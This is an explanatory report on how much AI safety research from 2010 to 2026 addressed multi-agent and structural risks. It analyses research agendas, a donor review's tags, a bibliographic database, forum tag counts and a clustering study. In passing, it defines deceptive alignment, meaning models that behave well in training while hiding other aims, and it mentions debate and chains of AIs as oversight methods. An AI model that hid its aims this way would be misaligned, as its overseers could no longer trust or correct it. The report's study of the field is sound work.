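# How much AI safety research has addressed multi-agent and structural risks, 2010 to 2026

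## The claim of neglect and the terms needed to test it

AI safety is the study of how to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Its best-known technical problem is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Researchers typically try to make a single system more reliable, easier to inspect or more faithful to its instructions. But AI can also cause harm in other ways. A person can use a working system as a weapon. Several systems can interact badly even when each does what its owner wants. Competition over AI can push companies and governments to take risks that none of them would choose alone. A threat model is an account of who or what causes harm and how. The neglect claim, which critics inside the field have made since about 2020, is that safety research concentrated on single misaligned systems and gave the other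 threat models too little attention.

### Where the claim comes from

Critch and Krueger (2020) gave an early and detailed version of the claim of neglect in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They treat the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand a task to AI systems, and label each case by the number of human parties and then the number of systems. One person instructing one assistant is single/single delegation, while several governments each relying on its own military AI would be multi/multi. They wrote that much of the technical work people cited as relevant to catastrophic risk had "focussed primarily on single/single delegation".

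Critch and Krueger thought this was a problem because single/single delegation is unlikely to last. Outsiders will want a share in the control of any powerful system, and its creators may disagree over how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups have strong reasons to build their own. There will therefore probably be many systems, and many people with a stake in them, soon after anyone learns to delegate well to one powerful system. Critch and Krueger left open whether society would cope without technical preparation. As a reason for hope, they cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which countries signed 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. As a reason for concern, they cited the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attributed to competing parties' trading algorithms. They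 favoured preparing early as a value judgement and offered no forecast.

Critch and Krueger's evidence for the neglect is thinner than their argument for why it would matter. They compared their agenda with five earlier ones, from 2014 to 2018, and found that four did not directly address AI systems serving multiple stakeholders. The exception was a 2015 list of research priorities with a section on law and ethics. These agendas show what some prominent researchers planned, which may differ from what the field went on to do. The "multiple stakeholders" test is also narrower than it looks, since a paper about many AI systems with one owner would fail it. Critch and Krueger did not want to abandon the single/single case, either. Twelve of their twenty-nine research directions belong to it, and only four are multi/multi.

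*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells stories about multipolar scenarios, which are futures where several powerful AI systems, or actors equipped with AI, coexist and none dominates. In the story Critch calls the Production Web, companies adopt software that automates management, and companies that hold back fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, regulators lose track of them, and the companies eventually use up resources that people need to live. Critch retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of dropping out, and the ending was the same. He argued that competitive pressure drives the process regardless of who takes each step, so fixing or shutting down one company's system would not stop it.

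In that post, Critch wrote that among researchers worried about human extinction, it was mostly people in the humanities and social sciences who had noticed such processes, and that the processes were getting "too little technical attention". He did not say that computer scientists in general ignored them, and he described multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, as increasingly popular. But he thought the people doing this work and the people thinking technically about extinction were almost separate groups. Anyone testing his claim therefore has to decide whether multi-agent research by people outside the safety community counts as safety research.

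A few months earlier, Critch had scored ten research areas for neglect in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. Higher scores meant greater neglect, and he called them entirely subjective. The scores did not simply rise with the number of agents. For 2020, he gave 7 out of 10 to accountability in machine learning, which he placed in the multi/multi class, but only 4 to multi-agent reinforcement learning, a score he expected to fall to 0 by 2030. He gave the highest score, 8, to agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is, which he classed as single-system work.

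Five years later, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, still called multi-agent risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied". They explained that few multi-agent systems were in use and that the problems of a single agent remained unsolved. The forum post *What we're missing* argues that structural risks, which arise from incentives and institutions, are also neglected.

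Other researchers dispute both that multi-agent and structural risks have been neglected and that the neglect matters. Whether they have been neglected depends largely on what counts as safety research. Sceptics who doubt that it matters argue that an AI that lets its company's own shareholders starve is misaligned in the ordinary sense, so the Production Web is one more reason to work on aligning single systems. They add that well-aligned systems could warn their owners of a coming disaster and help them negotiate a way out. The story can survive this objection if alignment comes in degrees and each company's board accepts slightly looser oversight to keep up with the others, but it then depends on how much of an advantage looser oversight gives.

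### Accidents, misuse and structure

The usual vocabulary for these arguments comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). At the time, most analysts divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. Accident risks involve systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Misuse risks involve people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, such as by making a deepfake (a realistic but synthetic video or recording) to disrupt an election. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective, which concerns how a technology shapes the environment and incentives people face when they make decisions.

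Their main example is nuclear deterrence. A state deters attack by keeping missiles and submarines that would survive a first strike. Better data collection and processing might let a rival find them. The state would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, before it lost those weapons. War could follow even if no AI system malfunctioned, nobody misused one, and the fighting involved no AI.

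The structural view suggests a different remedy from the other two. For a misuse risk, one looks for the malicious person and tries to change their motives or access, and for an accident, one looks for an engineer who could have been more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural view starts from cases where changing any one party's behaviour would barely change the risk. They compare it to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche instead of who set it off.

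Real cases can fit more than one category. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in an accident that had structural causes. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Some would not even call the crash an accident. In the discussion under *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), one commenter placed negligent but unintended harm between accident and misuse. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah said there that "structural" suggested to him that nobody in particular was in the wrong.

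This makes counting difficult. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), Whittlestone and a co-author argued that structure is primarily a way of looking at a risk, not a fixed list of risks. On that reading it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, because one can look at any risk this way. They do allow a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, provided that one admits its boundaries are vague. Counting research is somewhat easier than dividing up risk, since a reader can at least check whether a paper studies incentives, competition or institutions. But because the boundaries are vague, two careful readers could still classify the same paper differently.

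Accident risk is also broader than misalignment, because it includes harm from systems that have the intended aim but perform badly, such as a self-driving car that fails to recognise a cyclist. Some later schemes separate such failures from misalignment, including Google DeepMind's, whose four risk areas are misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In what follows, "misalignment risk" means harm from a system pursuing unintended aims and excludes harm from ordinary incompetence.

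### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Multi-agent risk is the risk of harm from interaction among several AI systems. Hammond and colleagues exclude risks that could arise in essentially the same way with only one system, such as the standard alignment problem. They sort the remaining failures by the agents' objectives and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents with identical objectives fail to act together. To illustrate this, Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Both models had the goal of clearing the road, but they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the experimenters built in the conflicting conventions, the result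 shows that such failures are possible but is little evidence of how common they would be.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any situation in which agents with partly different objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for another (economists call such an outcome Pareto inefficient). Overfishing is a standard example. The GovSim benchmark tested 15 language models in simulations of this kind of problem, involving a shared lake, a common pasture and pollution. Even the most advanced models sustained the resource in only 54% of runs.

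Collusion is cooperation that other people have good reason to oppose. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017, and researchers studying the effects found that margins rose by 28% in markets with only two sellers. Software can learn, without any instruction to collude, that high prices are profitable, which makes it hard to say who intended what.

A paper can involve several AI systems without being about multi-agent risk. Hammond and colleagues observe that a growing number of proposals for safer AI are implicitly multi-agent. For example, a researcher may have two models debate each other so that a human judge can catch a dishonest one. This method involves two agents, but it is meant to address misalignment. Classifying such work by method rather than by threat model can therefore change the count of multi-agent research.

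### Why multi-agent and structural risk are not the same

People often find it convenient to treat multi-agent and structural risks as one neglected topic, and the two do overlap a good deal. In the Production Web scenario, automated companies interact with one another (multi-agent) under competitive pressure that no single company controls (structural). Hammond and colleagues' definition of conflict even includes a "race to the bottom on legislation" between governments.

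Still, either kind of risk can occur without the other. Two trading agents that learn to collude are a multi-agent problem, and one can study how they do it without asking why their owners deployed them. The driving experiment is a purer case, because the two models had no competing interests. Conversely, suppose several firms each run a single AI system, the systems never interact, and every firm cuts its safety testing for fear of losing customers to the others. That race is a structural problem but not a multi-agent one, because the definition used above concerns interaction among AI systems, not among firms.

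Critch's post tells a story about two countries that use AI to monitor each other's weapons. In one version, the detection systems retaliate automatically. In the other, human officers read the alerts and follow orders to retaliate. A false alarm starts a catastrophic war in both versions. Putting people back in the loop removes the direct interaction between machines but leaves the structural part, the policy of deterring threats with threats, in place. A researcher who worked only on communication between AI systems would address the automatic version and could miss the other. A survey that counts multi-agent and structural research together might therefore hide a shortage in one of them.

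### What a share measures

Most of the available evidence comes as shares. A share is the number of items in a category divided by the number of items counted as safety research:

share = items in the category ÷ all items counted as safety research

Both the numerator and the denominator depend on decisions about what to count, and the denominator is easy to overlook. Suppose a bibliography lists 200 safety papers, of which 10 concern multi-agent risk. The share is 5%. If the compiler decides that another 100 papers on multi-agent learning also belong in the field, the share becomes 110 out of 300, or about 37%, although the research itself hasn't changed.

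The result also depends on what is counted. Papers record finished work that suits publication. Forum posts take less work to write and include much argument, commentary and half-formed thinking, so a new worry may appear in them years before it appears in papers. Dollar totals reflect funders' choices and give most weight to projects that need large teams or expensive computing. Counts of people, usually in full-time equivalents (one person's full working time), come closest to measuring effort, though they depend on estimates of how people divide their time.

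These measures can give very different results for the same field. For example, a field might have nine researchers who study the inner workings of single models. In a year, each costs $1 million, including computing, and writes one paper. A tenth researcher works on the theory of multi-agent conflict, costs $100,000 and writes three papers. Multi-agent work then accounts for 10% of the researchers, 25% of the papers and about 1% of the spending. All three figures are correct, so critics and defenders of the field could each cite the one that supports their case.

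People in this debate tend to mix up three questions: how much work was done, what share of the field it made up, and whether that share was too small. The amount of work and its share can move in opposite directions. If multi-agent papers go from 10 a year to 30 while all safety papers go from 100 to 600, the work has tripled but its share has halved. Judging whether the share was too small also requires a standard for how large it should have been.

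Critch's own scores depend on that standard. Human-robot interaction was already an established research area in 2020, and he said that by absolute size he would have given it a neglect score of about 3 out of 10. He gave it 4 because he wanted nearly all AI research to move towards it. A large area can therefore count as neglected if someone thinks it should be much larger. A small share may also be about right if single-system alignment has to come first, or if economists and political scientists already do much of the relevant work under other names. Critch also wrote for students and researchers choosing which area to work in next. They need to know how much one more person would add, which depends on the problems still open in an area as well as on its present share.

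## Literature reviews and bibliographies, 2010 to 2021

Literature reviews make it easier to estimate what share of AI safety research addressed multi-agent and structural risks, because the papers are already collected. Three sources are useful for 2010 to 2021: a survey of proposals from the middle of the decade, a yearly review for donors, and a bibliographic database. None was compiled to test the claim that these risks are neglected, so their categories were not chosen to support or refute it. For the same reason, none has a category for multi-agent or structural risk as such, which makes them awkward to use.

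### Before 2016

There is little evidence for the first half of the decade. Riedel and Deibel, who built the database, collected some papers from 2015 and earlier but left them out of their analysis because organisations' early records were often incomplete and filling the gaps took too much work. There is therefore no reliable total of AI safety papers for these years from which to calculate the share on multi-agent and structural risks.

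Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 survey, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, is the best guide to what people were proposing. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human breadth of ability.) They sorted proposals into actions for society, external constraints on an AI system, and ways of designing a system to be safe from the inside. The proposals for society ranged from regulating research to giving up the technology altogether, so the early literature covered more than the design of machines. One external constraint was a chain of AIs in which each system watches a slightly more powerful one, with humans at the bottom. Like the debate method described earlier, it uses multiple agents to control a single dangerous system. The survey can't be used to estimate the share of research on multi-agent or structural risk, because it classifies remedies, and a remedy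 such as regulation can address almost any threat model.

### A yearly review for donors

From 2016 to 2021, a pseudonymous author published a long review each December on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two sites where many people in the field post. The reviews aimed to help donors compare each safety organisation's output with its spending. In 2020 and 2021, the reviewer ended the write-up of each piece with a topic tag, such as "ValueLearning" or "Forecasting". They called the tags unscientific and warned that a piece might fit several, but gave each piece only one. This is single-label coding, so a paper on two subjects counts towards only one of them.

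The reviewer did not add the tags up. A fresh tally of both reviews gives the following figures.

| Tag | 2020 review | 2021 review |
|---|---|---|
| GameTheory | no such tag | 6 (5.5%) |
| Scenarios | no such tag | 2 (1.8%) |
| Strategy | 16 (15.1%) | 15 (13.8%) |
| Politics (2020) or Policy (2021) | 11 (10.4%) | 18 (16.5%) |
| Forecasting | 18 (17.0%) | 13 (11.9%) |
| All other tags | 61 (57.5%) | 55 (50.5%) |
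| Total | 106 | 109 |

The tally leaves out a job board, which had a tag in both years, and one 2020 paper whose tag was blank. It counts write-ups, so two papers that share a write-up count once.

GameTheory, the reviewer's nearest tag to a multi-agent category, was applied to six write-ups in 2021 but did not exist in the 2020 review. That review did cover two multi-agent papers from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems. One showed how AI systems deployed by different groups could end up in a bad equilibrium because they started from different beliefs. The other was about how AI teams could cooperate in building AIs that cooperate with one another. The reviewer tagged both AgentFoundations, along with mathematical work on single agents. Moving them to GameTheory would make the increase two to six instead of zero to six. That may be real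 growth, but four extra write-ups are weak evidence of a trend.

The same research group accounts for four of the six GameTheory write-ups in 2021, but the reviewer did not cover all organisations equally. The reviewer said that a small organisation with a single report would get complete coverage, whereas they had sampled only the papers that interested them most from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a productive university group in Berkeley. Work from small, specialised groups therefore probably makes up a larger share of the review than of the field. However, the reviewer also skipped much of the work on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical posts, and it is unknown how much of that work was multi-agent.

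Uneven coverage also explains some of the differences between 2020 and 2021, including part of the apparent growth in policy work. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, had 2 write-ups in 2020 and 14 in 2021. Without it, the share of policy work rises from 8.7% to 12.6%, a smaller increase than the table shows. The reviewer also dropped a Cambridge centre that had 8 write-ups in 2020, 5 of them on near-term issues.

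In the tally of the 2021 review, the tags for technical work on single systems, including value learning, interpretability and agent foundations, cover 24 write-ups, or 22%. Adding every overview, every paper on AI capabilities and everything tagged "Other" raises the share to only 36%. Policy accounts for 16.5%. One reader commented that about 90% of the review's articles seemed to propose some way of aligning a single AI and that almost none concerned government policy, but the tally supports neither claim. The reader also said that people paid lip service to a decentralised world without studying what it meant for safety.

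The reader asked what governments could do to make an AI takeover less likely, so they may have had something narrower in mind than the policy work, much of which was about nearer-term concerns. They were closer to right about decentralisation, on which the review contains only a handful of papers.

### Relevant work under other tags

Two more write-ups address multi-agent questions but are not tagged GameTheory. The first covers *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and a shorter companion piece, which discuss how humans and AIs with different goals can cooperate. The reviewer clearly distinguished this from the problem of getting an AI to do what its owner wants, but tagged the write-up Strategy. The second covers Critch's multipolar post, the source of the Production Web story, and is tagged Scenarios. Adding these two write-ups to the six tagged GameTheory gives 8 of 109, or 7.3%.

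One could also argue for seven by including a GameTheory paper on representing games as causal diagrams. Its method is multi-agent, but it may be most useful against misalignment, and the reviewer liked it partly because it might reveal when an agent has an incentive to deceive. The count by subject is therefore 6% or 7%.

The 2020 review has the same problem. It lists Critch and Krueger's research agenda under Overview and Critch's scores for ten research areas under Strategy. Someone searching the reviews by tag for evidence of neglect would miss the main texts that claimed it.

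The reviewer discussed these arguments, noting the idea in Critch and Krueger's agenda that single-system problems may deserve less outside attention because companies will solve them for profit. They were less convinced by the Production Web. They objected that the story seems to depend on perfect competition to force every company to be ruthlessly efficient, and perfect competition is normally good for consumers. Companies under that much pressure also could not afford to fortify themselves against humanity, or to antagonise customers they had just made rich. On the reviewer's most charitable reading, companies would exploit insecure property rights, and the solution might be something like a carbon tax.

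This is a reasonable objection to the story as Critch told it. But the reviewer's own remedy, a carbon tax, is structural, because it changes every company's incentives at once. The disagreement seems to be mostly about whether the danger is new and whether AI researchers are the right people to deal with it.

Structural research is harder to find than multi-agent research because it is spread over more tags. The 2021 Policy write-ups include a study of whether competition law would allow AI companies to cooperate on safety. According to the study, OpenAI's promise to help, rather than race, a rival that got close to AGI might break European Union rules. A review of collective action problems in AI is under Strategy. A proposal that developers consider their effect on the labour market is under NearTerm, and a paper on how AI could change the military balance between countries is under Forecasting.

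The broad tags also include work that isn't structural. Policy includes a statement condemning the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and a survey of where leading AI researchers would like to live. Strategy includes an argument for practising alignment on existing language models, which is very close to single-system research. A large share for Strategy and Policy shows that people were writing about institutions and plans, but not necessarily about how AI changes competition or incentives.

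Misuse never had a tag of its own, so its share of the research can't be measured from the tags. The 2020 review covers a paper on whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders (tagged Strategy), a report on the danger of exceptionally malevolent people gaining power (Politics), and a study of how AI might add to biological risks (OtherXrisk). The 2021 review adds experiments in which researchers used GPT-3, a language model, to write disinformation (Policy).

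A critic could therefore cite the 5.5% under GameTheory as evidence of neglect, while a defender could use the same review to reach 38% (41 of 109) by adding GameTheory, Scenarios, Strategy and Policy together. For multi-agent work, 6% or 7% is a better estimate than either, because it is based on what the papers are about. Structural work is harder to estimate, because someone would have to read each paper and decide how much of it concerned incentives or institutions.

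### A database of safety papers

At the end of 2020, Riedel and Deibel released a bibliographic database on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Its core is about 360 papers, books, reports and other traditionally formatted research items from 2016 to 2020, produced by 17 organisations with at least some focus on safety. They aimed for near-complete coverage of this core. The database also includes about 570 other items, such as older papers, blog posts and work from elsewhere, which they collected less thoroughly.

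Riedel and Deibel included a work only if it was motivated by the safety of transformative AI and contributed something substantial to it. They excluded a paper if its authors would probably have written it even without such concerns. Riedel explained in a comment that he meant whether the topic was unusually likely to lead to safety results, not what the authors' private motives were. They didn't require a paper to mention transformative AI, because researchers at some institutions might find that embarrassing. They couldn't include everything relevant to safety because there was far too much of it.

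This test would exclude most papers by the multi-agent learning researchers whom Critch placed outside the safety community, because people would study how software agents learn to play games or share a road whether or not anyone worried about transformative AI. The database therefore measures what the safety community did about the problem, but it can't show whether the wider research world was already doing enough.

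The boundary was also hard to apply consistently. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, pointed out that the database included a 2019 paper on making image classifiers more robust but omitted another from the same year with the same first author. The omitted paper had four times as many citations and would have topped that year's list by a wide margin. Steinhardt thought the main difference was that the included paper had co-authors at DeepMind, one of the 17 organisations. Riedel replied that such papers were borderline and that he would now lean towards dropping most of them, including DeepMind's. The database was a side project, and neither he nor Deibel had the technical expertise to judge every case.

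Steinhardt's example concerns robustness, but the same thing could easily happen with multi-agent work. The compilers could ask the Center on Long-Term Risk for a list of its publications, but if a university game theorist had written one relevant paper, they would have to find it through a review article or someone else's bibliography. Riedel and Deibel recognised this problem and therefore confined their main analysis to the 17 organisations.

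The collection has only two subject areas. "Technical safety" covers the design and understanding of AI systems, including alignment, robustness and the foundations of decision theory. "Meta safety" covers forecasting, governance, policy and plans for deployment. Multi-agent and structural research each span both areas. A proof about how two AI systems could bargain would presumably count as technical safety, and a proposal for a treaty between their owners as meta safety. Meta safety also includes forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, which may not concern either kind of risk. A rise in meta safety would therefore be weak evidence against the claim that multi-agent and structural risks have been neglected, and a rise in technical safety would be weak evidence for it.

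The compilers hoped to add finer categories later, such as philosophy, governance, transparency and alignment. The published analysis does not give the share of items on multi-agent topics, but anyone can download the database and reclassify the items to calculate it.

### The apparent drop in 2020

The database is more informative about how format affects trends. Riedel and Deibel found that the 17 organisations' output of technical papers fell by almost a third, from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. Many organisations, including the largest contributors, produced fewer technical papers, but the number of meta safety papers did not fall. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the difference, and were worried enough by it that they did not analyse how each organisation's output had changed over time.

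The fall looks much smaller when papers from all organisations are counted, including those without a safety focus. By that count, the database had 92 technical papers for 2019 and 82 for 2020, a fall of 11%. The number from outside the recognised safety organisations rose from 19 to 32, so others seem to have published more, although the database's coverage of them was patchy.

If web content such as blog posts is included, the total rises instead of falling, from 125 in 2019 to 161 in 2020, an increase of 29%. These totals appear to combine papers and web content, though the wording is ambiguous. If so, the number of web items went from 33 to 79. That jump is too large to take at face value, since the compilers described their collection of blog posts as very haphazard. A typical post is also a smaller piece of research than a typical paper. Someone could use this database to report that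 technical safety research fell by a third, fell slightly or grew by more than a quarter.

The original drop has several possible explanations. The pandemic may have reduced the number of conference papers, which accounted for most of the drop, but conference papers on meta safety increased in the same year. Organisations may not have heard about their researchers' newest papers by the end of 2020, and review articles could not list work that came out after them. These delays probably lowered the 2020 figures, but they do not explain why only the number of technical papers fell. Researchers may also have moved from writing papers to writing posts, or from safety organisations to other employers. Riedel and Deibel thought their data did not strongly support any of these explanations.

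The way they dated papers should have raised the count for the latest year by moving older work into it, which makes a drop in that year more surprising. They dated a preprint, a paper released before formal publication, by when it first appeared, and changed the date once a journal or conference published it. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on decision theory, had been available since at least 2017 but counted towards 2020, when it was formally published. The count for a past year can therefore fall as its preprints are published and redated.

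The effect was extreme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field. The institute had stopped publishing most of its research by default. Apart from some blog posts, its only 2020 items in the database were papers it had first released several years earlier. Its 2020 count therefore reflects slow journal publication and almost none of the work its researchers did that year.

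These problems especially affect multi-agent and structural work because so much of the early argument took place outside journals and conferences. Critch published his multipolar stories as a forum post, and a Center on Long-Term Risk researcher wrote about bad equilibria between AI systems in another. The rules for the database's core would exclude such posts unless they later became papers, which would then count as new research in the year they were published. A bibliography of papers can therefore make neglect appear to last longer than it did, and then show a sudden burst of interest.

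## Posts and tags on the safety forums

Much of the work missing from bibliographies of papers is on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum and the Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018. For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 articles from the Alignment Forum and only 707 papers from the main preprint server. They found that theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work in papers. Much of the early writing on multi-agent and structural risks was theoretical, so a count of posts should include more of it than a count of papers.

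According to *Media channels*, a 2026 guide to the field's websites, Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong. LessWrong's figures therefore include the Alignment Forum's, and adding the two would count those posts twice.

### How posts get their tags

Readers find old posts on these sites through tags, which are subject labels. LessWrong began experimenting with tags in April 2020 and let users create their own that July. The EA Forum introduced them in June 2020. On both sites, users apply the tags and vote on how relevant each one is to a post. A post can have several tags, whereas the donor review gave each write-up only one. A post on arms races, for example, might count under both AI Governance and Game Theory.

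Posts written before 2020 were tagged retroactively. In *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread*, a 2020 post, the LessWrong team asked volunteers to tag ten years of archives. It encouraged them to apply whatever tags felt right, create any that were missing and tidy up later. One volunteer created a tag for category theory, a branch of mathematics, while admitting to knowing very little about it. Within weeks, the volunteers had finished the 4,735 posts with at least 25 points from readers' votes, but a post counted as done even if its only tag was a broad one such as AI. An early post about conflict between AI systems may therefore carry only the AI tag, and a less popular one may have no tag at all.

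When a new tag is created, users also add it to older posts. In a note apparently from Christmas 2022, a LessWrong editor listed Multipolar Scenarios among the important new tags of the past year, so the posts under it from 2015, 2020 and 2021 were probably tagged retroactively. The log on the Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* page shows that around April 2024, one user added the tag to a post from December 2020 and another from June 2023, apparently on the same day. The tag has a few dozen posts, so these additions noticeably increased its count, although neither post was new.

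### What the tags count

The figures below come from LessWrong's list of tags, which is undated.

| Tag | Posts |
|---|---|
| AI (all posts on the subject) | 20,017 |
| Interpretability | 1,493 |
| AI Governance | 1,132 |
| Game Theory | 431 |
| Coordination / Cooperation | 387 |
| Deceptive Alignment | 384 |
| Economic Consequences of AGI | 152 |
| Multipolar Scenarios | 34 |
| AI Misuse | 19 |
| AI arms race | 17 |
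| AI Racing | 10 |
| Multi-Agent Safety | 8 |

At first sight, these counts strongly support the neglect claim. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has 44 times as many posts as Multipolar Scenarios. Deceptive Alignment, which covers models that behave well in training while hiding other aims, has 11 times as many. The age of the tags doesn't obviously explain the gap between Deceptive Alignment and Multipolar Scenarios, since an editor added both to the site's main list of tags in the same edit.

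However, a small count may only mean that people use a different tag. Although the forum does not neglect alignment, LessWrong's AI Alignment tag has only 8 posts, the same number as Multi-Agent Safety. People writing about alignment use the general AI tag or a narrower one, such as Inner Alignment (433 posts). Two tags in the table, AI arms race and AI Racing, seem to split a single subject. Critch's post scoring ten research areas for neglect is not among those LessWrong lists by date under Multipolar Scenarios, although his Production Web post is.

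Posts with a recognisably multi-agent tag amount to between 0.2% and 4.3% of the number tagged AI, which is too wide a range to be much use. The lower figure counts only the 34 posts tagged Multipolar Scenarios. The upper figure adds Multi-Agent Safety, Game Theory and Coordination / Cooperation, for a total of at most 860 posts. The true total is lower because some posts carry two or more of these tags. Many of the game theory posts probably have nothing to do with AI, since LessWrong is a forum about human reasoning in general. The upper figure is still below the 6% or 7% in the 2021 donor review, but the AI tag is a much looser denominator than the review's selection of research.

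Few posts are about misuse, even on a generous count. LessWrong's *AI Misuse* page defines the subject broadly, as people using AI in ways that harm humanity, but only 19 posts have the tag. Other posts on misuse are presumably tagged Biosecurity (88), Jailbreaking (39), AI Persuasion (34) or Autonomous Weapons (27). Including all of these gives at most 207 posts, about 1% of the AI total, and some of the biosecurity posts will be about natural diseases. The count could still be too low, mainly if writers on misuse mostly chose the governance tag.

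*AI Governance* is the only large tag that might contain much structural work, but it covers far more. LessWrong's page for the tag describes the subject as how society can benefit from increasingly powerful AI, and includes policy, economics, sociology and law. One post under it is a campaign group's report on its progress towards an international ban on superintelligence.

The EA Forum's list of topics doesn't give post counts, so there is no total to compare with LessWrong's 1,132. The posts under the EA Forum's *AI governance* tag are very mixed. They include *What we're missing* (the post on the neglect of structural risks), a widely read essay on scientists who wrongly believed they were in an arms race, a career guide for Singapore, news of the merger of DeepMind and Google Brain, and a post about how well language models solve graph theory problems. The tag also includes a link to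 a report on preventing conflict between AI systems. That link does not appear under the forum's separate Cooperative AI tag, so a count of Cooperative AI posts alone would miss it.

### Posts by year

Post dates on both sites give a rough trend for two of the small tags. The table is a new count of posts under LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* tag and the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI* tag. LessWrong has no *Cooperative AI* tag.

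| | 2015 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multipolar Scenarios (LessWrong) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Cooperative AI (EA Forum) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Cooperative AI, without recruitment posts and annual reports | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Neither tag has any posts from 2016 to 2019. The dated LessWrong list stops in September 2025 and has 27 posts, while the site's own total is 34. The missing seven may be newer posts or old ones tagged recently, so the figure for 2025 could be too low.

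The number of posts tagged Multipolar Scenarios shows no clear growth after 2020. If the total number of AI posts increased over the same period, the tag's share fell, but LessWrong gives no yearly AI totals from which to calculate it. The tagged posts also vary in subject. Two of the seven from 2023 appear from their titles to be about building agents out of language models. One from 2024 proposes using a system of several agents to achieve alignment, so its method is multi-agent, but the threat it addresses may not be.

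Many of the 28 posts tagged Cooperative AI are not research, so the tag's apparently steady growth is a poor measure of research activity. Twelve advertise jobs, courses, fellowships or grants, and two more are organisations' annual reports. The remaining 14 include the announcement of Hammond and colleagues' report and one researcher's reflections on a two-month project. Four a year is hardly a research literature. However, the advertisements suggest that by 2024 and 2025 organisations were paying doctoral students and research fellows to work on cooperation. A count of research posts would miss this, and papers from those people would come later.

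### Grouping articles by their text

Tags depend on what volunteers notice. Kirchner and colleagues avoided this problem by using an algorithm to group articles by their wording. For this analysis, they left out the blogs, books, interviews and newsletters in their collection and used only Alignment Forum posts and preprints, which were the largest sources and had a consistent format.

The researchers first gave each article's title and abstract to SPECTER, a language model that converts a text into a list of 768 numbers called an embedding. Forum posts often have no abstract, so the researchers used the first two to five paragraphs instead. Articles on similar subjects get similar numbers, so one can treat each article as a point in space and measure how far apart any two are.

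They then grouped the articles using k-means, a standard method. It places a chosen number of centres among the points, assigns each article to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its articles, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing. They chose five groups after checking how closely the articles fitted their centres for different numbers of groups, and acknowledged that this choice was partly subjective.

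| Group | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | 30.9% |
| Value alignment | 670 | 20.9% |
| Tool alignment | 593 | 18.5% |
| Agent alignment | 567 | 17.7% |
| AI governance | 383 | 12.0% |
| Total | 3,201 | 100% |

An algorithm produced the groups, and Kirchner and colleagues chose their names by looking at who had written the most in each group, then checked the names against the most common words. "Agent alignment" is about systems that act in an environment, and "tool alignment" is about systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models. An appendix labels these two groups "reinforcement learning" and "language modeling". The governance group is meant to cover political, economic, military and ethical questions, so it would include structural research, among other things. Neither multi-agent risk nor misuse has its own group.

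The groups contain 3,201 articles, 356 more than the combined total of 2,138 forum posts and 707 preprints. Kirchner and colleagues collected the forum posts a second time, 11 weeks after the first, but new posts would explain only about a quarter of the gap, because the forum and the preprint server together were producing somewhat more than 400 articles a year. If the extra articles are errors and none of them is in the governance group, governance would be 13.5% of the total instead of 12%. If many of them are in that group, its share would be lower than 12%.

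A bigger problem for the governance figure is that the collection left out the EA Forum, where people post a great deal about policy, and used LessWrong only as a baseline. The 12% therefore covers only technical papers and one technical forum, and governance's share across all three forums was probably higher.

The collection also draws on the sources in the previous section. Kirchner and colleagues built their set of preprints by extending Riedel and Deibel's database, using the 2021 donor review among other lists. Their set therefore has the same gap in its coverage of multi-agent learning research from outside the safety community.

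They also found a steep fall in preprints after 2019, much like the one that had puzzled Riedel and Deibel. They suspected that they had missed recent papers, so they trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from other papers that alignment papers cited, and ran it on the preprint server's whole AI section. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times the number they had started with, and the fall disappeared. The result suggests that incomplete collection caused at least part of the fall. However, many of the added papers may not be safety research, because the classifier, given one alignment paper and one cited paper, would score the alignment paper higher only about three times in four.

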